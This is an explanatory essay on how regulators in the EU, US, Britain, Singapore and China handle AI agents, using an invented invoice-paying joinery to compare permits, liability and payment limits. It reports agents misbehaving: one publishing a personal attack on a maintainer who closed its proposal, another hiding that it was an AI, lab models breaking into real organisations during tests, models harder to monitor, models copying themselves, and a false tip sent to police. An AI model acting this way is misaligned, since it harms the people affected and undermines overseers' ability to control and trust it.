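Those words are written as if a human took the money. A bank can argue that the consumer made the payment, if the agent is a tool, or gave the agent the passcode, if it is more like a person. The consumer can reply that nobody authorised this particular payment, and the text does not make clear who is right. The joinery has even less protection, because those rules cover only consumers. Under state commercial law, its bank may be able to charge it even for an unauthorised transfer, if the order passed a commercially reasonable security check that both had agreed on.

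Private companies are writing their own rules to fill the gap. Wu lists several, including an open standard from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that lets shops sell through AI agents while remaining the legal seller. Shops in these arrangements agree in advance to deal with agents, which avoids disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity but doesn't help with shops that refuse.

### Rules for agents in open-source projects

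Early in 2026, volunteer-run software projects faced the same lack of rules on AI agents. By default, an open-source project allows anyone to read the code and propose a change, but forbids changing the code until a volunteer maintainer approves. When only people wrote proposals, the work of preparing one limited how many were submitted.

In February an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Matplotlib required every contribution to have a human who understood the change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for newcomers to learn on. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. The agent then published an article attacking him by name as a prejudiced gatekeeper, and later posted an apology. The rule made the refusal easy to justify, but it gave Shambaugh no power over the agent's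 anonymous operator.

Another agent, under the name Kai Gritun, sent about 100 proposals to nearly as many projects in the same month. Its profile did not disclose that it was an AI. Several projects accepted its code, apparently after reviewing it as they would anyone's. Their maintainers could not choose whether to work with an agent, because they did not know that they were working with one. Nothing suggests that the code was bad, and a project that cares only about quality might not mind.

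Software projects that have written rules on AI contributions have chosen very different ones. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. LLVM, a set of tools for building software, allows them if a human has reviewed the work and can answer questions about it. The Linux kernel also accepts code written with AI, but doesn't let an AI agent add the "Signed-off-by" line with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit it. An AI agent can commit the joinery to buying plywood, then, but can't sign for a change to the kernel. The difference makes sense because the merchant mainly needs the joinery to pay, whoever clicked the button, whereas the kernel's maintainers need someone who knows where the code came from.

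Even with rules like these, maintainers still have to read whatever arrives. In February, GitHub, the website that hosts most of these projects, began letting maintainers turn off outside proposals or accept them only from approved collaborators. This keeps out undisclosed agents, but it also keeps out the newcomers for whom Matplotlib had been saving its easy tasks.

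## What defaults are governments now setting for AI agents?

A small firm in Munich, San Francisco, London, Singapore or Shenzhen can use a general-purpose AI agent to process its invoices without official approval. None of these places requires a general permit for AI agents. They differ in the duties that apply once an agent is in use and in how much control officials have over the models that agents run on.

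### The European Union's two lists

Most of the rules in the EU's AI Act apply to particular uses of AI. The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. A second list covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, which are legal but carry extra duties. A use on neither list, such as paying a joinery's bills, needs no approval.

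The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover agents, so they are not a separate category. The ban on harmful manipulation therefore applies to them. Since 2 August 2026, makers of agents that deal with people must also design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, notes that the Commission's guidance on this duty gives agents as an example. If the joinery's agent emails the timber merchant about a late delivery, the clerk who reads the message should be able to tell that an AI wrote it.

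The EU's duties for high-risk uses have not started. In June 2026 EU governments approved a delay until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys. Once the duties start, the makers of most listed systems will check their own compliance and declare it. This is closer to American self-certification than to the type approval that Tesla needed from the Dutch regulator.

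General-purpose agents are hard to classify under this scheme because the category depends on a product's intended use. Suppose a company sells its agent for bookkeeping, and the joinery's owner asks it to rank applicants for a carpentry job. Under the Act, someone who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can become its "provider" and take on the maker's duties, including technical documentation. The owner has probably never heard of this rule and could not document a model that only its developer understands.

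### Can the AI Office supervise agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on assumptions that don't hold for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that it is clear which companies have which duties. The joinery, for example, can connect its agent to new tools at any time, and the supplier can replace the model. If the agent then pays a forged invoice, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the agent's maker or the owner who gave it access to the bank account.

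Critics also doubt the institutions. Industry helps write the standards and codes that spell out its own duties, which could weaken those duties. Enforcement is also split. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most products that other companies build on them. An agent that a Dutch firm builds on an American model could therefore have two supervisors, each with part of the evidence. Testing agents also takes expertise that governments struggle to hire. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

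The Commission has responded by regulating agents through their underlying models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" through its rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission can designate a model as posing "systemic risk" because of its autonomy and ability to use tools. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. This approach answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't address divided authority or staffing. The Commission also calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and is seeking contractors to help evaluate agents' safety.

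The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules came from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, and has asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

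Lawyers told Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the research exemption in the EU AI Act puts testing outside the Act. The exemption covers testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The labs had meant to run simulations, but their models reached real organisations. The drafters do not seem to have considered a simulated test that accidentally becomes a real-world one. The Commission can point out that developers of systemic-risk models must also assess risks that stem from a model's development. That is a decent argument if the model was already on sale.

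If the Commission wins that argument, it can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to use all these powers. The signatories also want the EU to check developers' claims about matters such as computing power, since the strictest duties depend on those claims.

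### The United States: prosecutors, advice and a Californian rule

The United States has no federal statute on AI agents. Baker McKenzie finds few American laws or court decisions that mention them. The default is therefore to allow AI agents, except where an older closed licensing regime applies, as in medicine and law.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack. According to Baker McKenzie, the order specifically mentions criminals who use agents to access data illegally. The order changes which cases prosecutors pursue but not what counts as unlawful access, which is the question in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

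Other federal work on agents is advisory. The cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have recommended that organisations give agents only the access they need, keep logs and make someone clearly accountable. NIST, the federal standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents early in 2026, and companies will be free to ignore what it produces. Such advice can still matter in a lawsuit. If the joinery gives its agent unlimited access to the bank account and keeps no logs, a supplier's lawyer can show the court that federal agencies had warned against both.

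California has gone further with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Suppose the joinery's agent falsely tells other customers by email that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and the supplier loses orders. The owner cannot defend against the supplier's claim by arguing that nobody told the agent to write the email.

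The statute removes one defence without making anyone automatically liable, so the supplier must still prove its case. It also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can therefore no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Reed and colleagues give nearly the same reason for checking agents beforehand, that the responsible firm could not foresee what its agent did. How much the statute changes will depend on how readily judges accept that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. This should become harder to argue as companies publish more accounts of agents misbehaving.

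### Britain: data protection as the way in

The British government has preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, who regulate how it is used. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025) note that the government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not yet passed any. They recommend creating a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development and updating the law on agents.

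For now, the most active official body is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. It has contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments in which agents got round protections. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). California's legislature put a similar principle into statute, while the ICO considers it already implied by existing law.

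On 8 October 2026 the ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document sets out the ICO's current expectations on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions, and asks how organisations are coping with each (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). One of the harder questions is who counts as the "controller", the organisation responsible for how personal data is used. The joinery decides what its agent is for, but the supplier may decide what the agent stores and where.

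Nothing in the document is binding, but the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. In January the ICO had told readers not to treat its first report on agents as guidance. Britain's regulator is gradually filling the gap in the law without a new act of Parliament, so companies that want to influence the result have reason to supply evidence. The ICO's record suggests that this approach can work to some extent, since ten large AI developers have changed how they handle personal data, or promised to, after two years of scrutiny.

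Data protection law contains a little default deny. A firm that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first assess that risk in writing. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it must consult the ICO before it starts. Once it starts, it must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. The ICO can also order the firm to stop using the data.

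These duties concern personal data, so they cover only some of what agents do wrong. The joinery's owner must probably tell the ICO if the agent sends the staff's salaries and bank details to a supplier, but may have no such duty if it pays €40,000 to a fraudster.

### Singapore: permission with a manual

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, which it described as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Under the framework, organisations should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, keep a person accountable at important points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train its users.

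In May the government added case studies and advice on harder situations, including several agents working together and agents supplied by other companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The new material also covers automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Uber's safety driver in Tempe had a similar problem, and an owner who has approved two hundred correct payments in a row will probably not read the next one closely.

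The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. They must also report significant breaches of personal data, and the data protection regulator can order them to stop using the data. The government has thus kept default allow while telling companies how to use agents carefully before anything has gone badly wrong. American brokers, by contrast, often had to learn what the Market Access Rule required from each other's fines. However, nobody has to tell Singapore's government which agents are in use or how they fail, so officials may struggle to know whether anyone follows the advice.

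### China: promotion and registration together

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued joint guidelines on the "standardized application and innovative development" of AI agents (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). China wants agents to spread quickly, and had already set a target for more than 70 percent of potential users to adopt smart devices and agents by 2027. According to Coinlive, the guidelines also call for grading agents by risk, giving them digital identities and registering them, with stricter filing and testing in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare.

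Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes China's guidelines as the first time the country has treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. But the guidelines are a policy document addressed largely to ministries and local governments. Until those bodies write detailed rules, a firm does not need permission to use an agent internally.

Since August 2023, companies in China whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, which can have a service suspended. In practice developers wait for clearance before a public launch, so China already has something close to default deny for models. However, the assessments concentrate on the content a model produces, and a model that gives politically acceptable answers can still pay a forged invoice. Operators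 of computer networks must also report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within hours, and this would cover an agent that broke into another company's systems.

### Permission to train a model

Some heads of American AI companies now want restrictions before a powerful model exists. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

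Amodei gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most advanced labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators into their offices. The government could block training it judged too risky. Labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A power to block training, unlike a licensing requirement, keeps the default at allow, because training goes ahead if officials do nothing. The required assessments would give officials more warning than they have now, and the default would be deny during the short waiting period.

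On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To pass a limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. This proposal is closer to default deny throughout, but no official would give permission.

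OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is unrelated to the company Amazon sued. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, because that can make a model far more capable without improving its text prediction. Companies could game California's disengagement figures in much the same way.

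David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out their competitors. North Carolina's dentists, for example, said they were protecting the public when they tried to stop cheap teeth whitening. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already employs safety researchers and works with outside evaluators, so the new duties would cost it less than they would cost a smaller company trying to catch up.

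Defenders of the plan can answer that it covers only frontier labs, so most companies that sell AI products, including those that build agents on other firms' models, would have no new duties. A block or waiting period would also set back the leading labs most, and these currently include Anthropic. A company's motive is also weak evidence of whether its warning is true, particularly when its own models have broken into other organisations. The remaining dispute is about details missing from Sacks's label, chiefly who sets the threshold. If the labs write the test, incumbents can shape it in their own favour, as Gardhouse and colleagues fear will happen with European standards. An agency with its own testers would be harder to capture, but it would need far more than 36 of them.

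Rules for training could cover dangers that rules for deploying agents miss. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, when no customer had deployed anything. But people can build any number of agents on a model that has passed a check under training rules, and that check will not show whether the joinery's agent can recognise a forged invoice.

| Jurisdiction | Default for a general-purpose agent, December 2026 | Duty to report | Power to stop |
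|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allow, apart from banned practices; extra duties for listed uses from December 2027 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models; personal data breaches | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| United States | Allow, apart from licensed professions | No federal duty specific to agents; California's largest developers report critical safety incidents | No federal power specific to agents; prosecution and lawsuits |
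| United Kingdom | Allow; consult the ICO first if a high risk to people's data remains | Personal data breaches, within 72 hours | The ICO can order a firm to stop using personal data |
| Singapore | Allow, with voluntary guidance | Significant personal data breaches | The data regulator can order a firm to stop using personal data |
| China | Allow inside a firm; many public services need clearance first | Serious cybersecurity incidents | Regulators can suspend a service |

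## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and what rules would follow?

The European Union, the United States, Britain, Singapore and China all let a joinery use an invoice-paying agent without asking permission, so the practical question is what conditions to attach. Many could be borrowed from the rules for cars, drones and trading algorithms, but some of those rules rely on features that software doesn't have.

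### A car has a number plate

Permits tied to a place carry over badly to AI agents. California can require a permit for a robotaxi in San Francisco because the car is physically there. The joinery's agent might run on a server in Ireland, use an American company's model and pay a supplier in Poland. Its maker can move it to another server in minutes, whereas Uber needed trucks to move its cars out of California. Rules tied to the customer's market carry over better, because a company that wants customers in Munich has to deal with European officials. But Reed and colleagues warn that if every country extends its rules to the same few AI suppliers, they will face contradictory duties, and their home governments may object.

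Accident counts are also less meaningful for AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the chain had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many there were. A count of agents would mean little, so regulators would do better to count completed tasks.

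Reed and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models may settle on the same strategy without any firm agreeing to it, so many firms can go wrong at once. Trading algorithms are a better guide to this risk than cars, because cars mostly crash one at a time.

A fleet of AI agents can be easier to stop than a fleet of cars, or impossible to stop. Cruise had to take about 950 cars off the road, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off every customer in minutes. Nobody can shut off a model that people have downloaded onto their own machines. AI models may also be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, according to Anthropic research from October 2026 cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Even a clean shutdown can do harm, for example if it comes on the day the joinery's agent was due to pay the wages.

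Software also has advantages, because an agent can log every step and testers can run it on thousands of old invoices overnight. Car companies use simulation too, but the text and web pages a bookkeeping agent works with are easier to reproduce accurately than a wet road at night. Getting someone to read the logs is harder. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its agent closely creates evidence against itself, while one that hardly looks can plausibly say it did not know.

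### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

One way to regulate agents is to base the rules on what an agent is about to do, not on what kind of agent it is. This suits agents because, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue, their risks change with their permissions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software tools into five classes, from R0 for reading data to R4 for actions that no backup can reverse, such as telling something to an outsider. An action counts as fully reversible only if someone saved the earlier state, the user can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Correcting a draft invoice could qualify, but emailing it to a customer could not. Any action the system doesn't recognise goes into R4, and the agent must ask before taking it. This is default deny for unfamiliar actions inside a system that otherwise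 lets the agent get on with its work.

They tested the idea on 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, and their gate would have required approval before that action every time. A simpler rule, which requires approval before any action that changes data, would have caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating a visit to a web page as a possible way for data to leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate required only nine more approvals than the simpler rule. But each required about 1,900, or 1.6 per run. At that rate, an agent that handled fifty invoices a month, one per run, would need about 80 approvals.

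People stop reading approval requests that arrive too often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do as well as by whether they can be undone. For medium risks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an approach in which the agent announces what it is doing and the user has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel.

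The classes are also open to dispute. When Sufi, who helped write the scheme, reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the ones already on the list, and most of the rest were stricter. If even Sufi's ratings often differ from the list, companies and regulators will argue about it too, so a statute would have to say who decides.

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a cruder list for contract law that would be easier to apply. Agents could make binding contracts in general, but not sell a firm's core assets or commit it above a set value, for example €1 million. German law already stops a firm's general commercial representative from selling the whole business. For everything else, the user would choose a grade of authority, shown to people as a traffic-light colour and readable by other software. If an airline's chatbot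 were labelled as able to sell tickets but not grant discounts, a customer could not rely on its promise of a discount. The approach suits contracts well, but a label does not help people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as the police officers who received Claude's false tip.

### Permission with conditions

A government could keep default allow but require each agent to identify itself, keep logs and have someone who must report incidents. This would address the main failure in Arizona before the Tempe crash, where officials had collected no information. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require traceability before harm forces courts to improvise, because current laws assume a simple chain from developer to business to user, which doesn't fit several agents working together.

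Arbel and colleagues compare identification to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They would go further and let AIs run a new kind of company owned by identifiable humans. Each of the company's acts would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the owners. Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is the wrong place to start. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan observes that the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but always through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Arbel and colleagues and Rajagopalan agree on the more urgent point, that someone has to be able to find a responsible human.

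Conditions are a weak safeguard against fraudsters, who won't meet them even though careful firms will. A reporting duty works better if those who report honestly get some protection. One model is American aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty for it.

Governments could also grant permission that lapses unless the company renews it with evidence. The EU does this for some medicines for serious illnesses, which it approves on incomplete data for one year at a time. The company then has to bring information to the regulator, as under a penalty default, and can't wait until it has so many customers that a ban is impractical. But renewal can become a formality, as Knight Capital's annual certificate did. Fixed terms also suit agents poorly, because their permission should lapse whenever the underlying model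 changes substantially.

Another option is to treat an application as approved if the regulator misses a deadline. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. A similar rule would have spared drone companies years of waiting, and it puts the burden of delay on the agency. But it could also approve applications that nobody has read. The European Commission could miss many deadlines with 36 people in its evaluation unit. A sensible version would start the clock only when the evidence is complete and grant limited permission if the regulator is late, for example by letting the agent operate with a low payment limit.

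### Making gatekeepers check

Agents vary widely, but most of them act through a few banks, payment firms and large websites. A law could require these companies to check an agent's identity and authority before dealing with it. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption of their scheme would be enough, and would require platforms and businesses to verify agents. The Market Access Rule similarly requires brokers to check orders they did not write.

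Regulators can influence suppliers through the firms they already supervise. Britain's financial regulator requires banks to obtain promises from the companies that run their outsourced services, including access for auditors and cooperation with the regulator. According to Reed and colleagues, this has led suppliers to offer special contract terms to financial firms. The British government can also designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then require tests and annual self-assessments directly from that supplier. Reed and colleagues expect the major AI suppliers to be candidates for designation.

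Gatekeepers also have their own interests. Amazon wants to check agents, but it sells a shopping assistant that competes with them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes to limit this conflict by ordinarily entitling users to send an agent in their place, requiring agents to disclose whom they act for and why, and requiring platforms to justify any restriction by pointing to a concrete or reasonably expected harm. That seems a fair exchange, but it would still miss agents that never pay or log in, and small websites would lack the resources to assess each visitor.

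### Liability alone, and Reed's doubt about it

The simplest option is to add no new permits or duties and make someone pay for harm. This is attractive because a company that expects to pay will test its product before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, leaving companies to fight over which of them pays.

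The account of responsibility developed by Chris Reed and colleagues shows why that fight is difficult. A court might treat the joinery's agent like a person the owner appointed or like a machine the owner chose to use, but the owner would not automatically be responsible for every failure of either. Responsibility depends on which risks the owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took. Risks are much harder to foresee when an agent chooses its own methods. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the joinery knows how it will use the model, but neither knows both. No one has both the knowledge and the control that would justify holding one party responsible for everything.

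Reed and colleagues would still hold the user primarily responsible, but they would also bring suppliers into the regulation and expect an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Firms already accept the risk that an employee may go rogue, and would accept the same risk from software. Reviewers would also need access to logs while the agent is running, and perhaps the authority to suspend it.

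The human standard is attractive because judges and accountants know what a competent bookkeeper does. But it applies to one decision at a time, and an agent can match a bookkeeper's error rate while making its errors in thousands of firms on the same day.

Others think Reed gives too much weight to the unpredictability of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that in several legal systems only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. A misdirected payment is an obvious kind of harm for an agent that makes payments, however strange the agent's reasoning. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that opacity is partly the developers' own choice, because they often prefer accuracy to predictability. It proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement for people injured by autonomous agents,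 mainly when deciding whether the developer owed them a duty of care. The proposal covers personal injury, so it would not help a supplier who lost money.

Outcome-based rules avoid some of the difficulty. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected that argument because the authority had chosen to use the system.

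Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that build the models. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, is less concerned, arguing that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of ordinary negligence law, which governs much of this area while few rules cover the release of models. California is testing developers' liability in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety.

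Liability works least well for very large losses. Gabriel Weil argues in a commentary for LawAI that AI harms will probably be traceable enough for lawsuits to work, but concedes that existing law falls short in deterring the largest ones. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to the law. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about losses beyond that amount. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) therefore recommends strict liability for some AI harms (meaning victims don't have to prove carelessness), compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

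Insurers would have reason to inspect what they cover, and could give a small joinery better advice than any regulator. But they need records of past losses to set a price, and they have few for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability without a practical way to insure could stop firms from using agents. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers alternatives, including immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault. Immunity would produce more information, but people harmed by an agent would lose a claim against the company.

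### A payment limit for the joinery

The following invented numbers make the options easier to compare. The joinery receives 50 invoices a month. Checking each one takes the owner three minutes, or $2 of working time. Suppose a check catches every mistake and the joinery never recovers a misdirected payment.

Letting the agent pay without a check makes sense if the expected loss is below $2. If *p* is the chance that a payment goes to the wrong place and *L* is its size, the condition is *p* × *L* < $2. For $500 payments, the agent can misdirect at most one payment in 250. By the 3/*n* rule, the owner can be 95 percent confident of this after 750 payments without an error. The number of error-free payments needed is 3*L*/2, which grows in proportion to the payment size.

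| Largest payment without a check | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean payments needed | Time at 50 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 10 | 30 | Under three weeks |
| $500 | 1 in 250 | 750 | 15 months |
| $5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 | 12.5 years |
| $50,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 | 125 years |

The sensible default changes as the possible loss grows. For $20 payments, the owner might as well let the agent pay, then read the log at the end of the month. At $500, the agent can prepare payments for the owner to approve, and the record of approvals provides evidence for raising the limit. At $50,000, the joinery could never collect enough evidence by itself, so the owner should not let the agent pay until someone else provides it. The owner should probably be stricter still, because a loss of that size could close the firm, and later gains could not make up for that.

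That evidence would have to come from the agent's supplier. If the supplier has 10,000 customers like the joinery and counts only one payment in ten as independent evidence, its count would reach 75,000 in six weeks. It could then wait another 60 days for complaints before calling the payments clean. This works only if the law or a contract requires the supplier to keep and share the records.

Being able to undo a payment also matters. Suppose the bank holds each payment for a day, and the owner catches four in five mistakes by skimming the list. The average loss from a misdirected $500 payment falls to $100, and the number of error-free payments needed falls from 750 to 150. Checks are less useful when the owner is tired. If they catch only half of the agent's mistakes, each check is worth half as much, so the acceptable error rate without checks doubles.

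Once the limit is $500, the agent stops and waits for the owner if any of these happens:

- It tries to pay a bank account that the owner has not confirmed, or one whose details have changed.
- It misdirects two payments in a batch of 100.
- Its payments in one day reach $2,000.
- Its log stops recording.

An agent that errs once in 250 payments has about a 6 percent chance of making two or more errors in a batch of 100, so false alarms would be uncommon. If its error rate rose to one in 20, the chance would be 96 percent. The daily cap keeps an agent from emptying the account with hundreds of small payments that are each within the $500 limit. Knight Capital's losses also came from a huge number of small trades. When the supplier changes the model, the owner goes back to approving each payment until the new version has passed a replay of old invoices and built up its own record.

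None of this needs a statute while the loss falls on the joinery, whose owner can choose the limits. But if one forged invoice fools every copy of the supplier's agent, 10,000 customers with a $500 limit each could lose $5 million in a day. Requiring the supplier to release each new model to 100 customers first would cut that to $50,000. Default allow can therefore suit an agent in one workshop, while releasing it to every workshop at once may call for something closer to default deny.

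### The objections from both sides

Advocates of permissionless innovation, who put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, would object that the probation is expensive. At $2 a check, 750 checks cost the joinery $1,500, and 10,000 such firms would spend $15 million. If the agent misdirects only one payment in 10,000, those checks would prevent an expected loss of about $37.50 per firm. The expense is certain, and firms that give up on agents because of the paperwork would go unnoticed. Pooling records partly meets this objection, since only the earliest customers need a long probation. But the objection remains strong against any law that requires every firm to go through the same probation.

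They can also argue that existing tools are good enough. Desai and Riedl (2026) criticise calls to regulate agents before they cause havoc, and look for solutions in ordinary software engineering instead of imposing rules for humans on software. In the joinery's case, a few lines of code at the bank could enforce the limits better than a court could. Hacker and Holweg, who favour new contract rules, see no major urgency to reform the EU's AI Act. This argument works best where the person who installs the safeguards also bears the loss, but a supplier that saves money by skipping a staged release does not bear most of its customers' losses.

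Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against potentially serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions also require whoever introduces a risky product or activity to prove that it is safe.

On this view, the invoice example is reassuring only because it assumes that a wrong payment is the worst that can happen. The agent also reads the inbox and visits websites, and a $500 limit does not stop it from sending the wage list to a stranger or breaking into a supplier's system. The AI models that entered real organisations during security tests in 2026 were also working on tasks people had given them. Kolt doubts that the usual methods of monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that act very fast, at very large scale, and for reasons nobody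 can interpret.

A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent can withstand deliberate fraud. A fraudster who knows how the limit works can wait until it rises to $5,000 before sending a forged invoice, and the previous 7,500 payments would have given no sign of it. The block on payments to unconfirmed bank accounts is a better defence than the error rate because it doesn't depend on past payments. It is a narrow default deny that even a firm that likes agents would probably want.

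Refusing permission also carries risks, which weakens the case for strong precaution. The joinery's human bookkeeper can fall for the same forgery, and a ban prevents people from gathering evidence that only real use can provide. Precaution is more persuasive for harms that no payment limit can contain, such as a model copying itself to machines its developer doesn't control. Neither the joinery nor its bank could test for that. A regulator would have to test the model before its release, because nobody could withdraw it afterwards.
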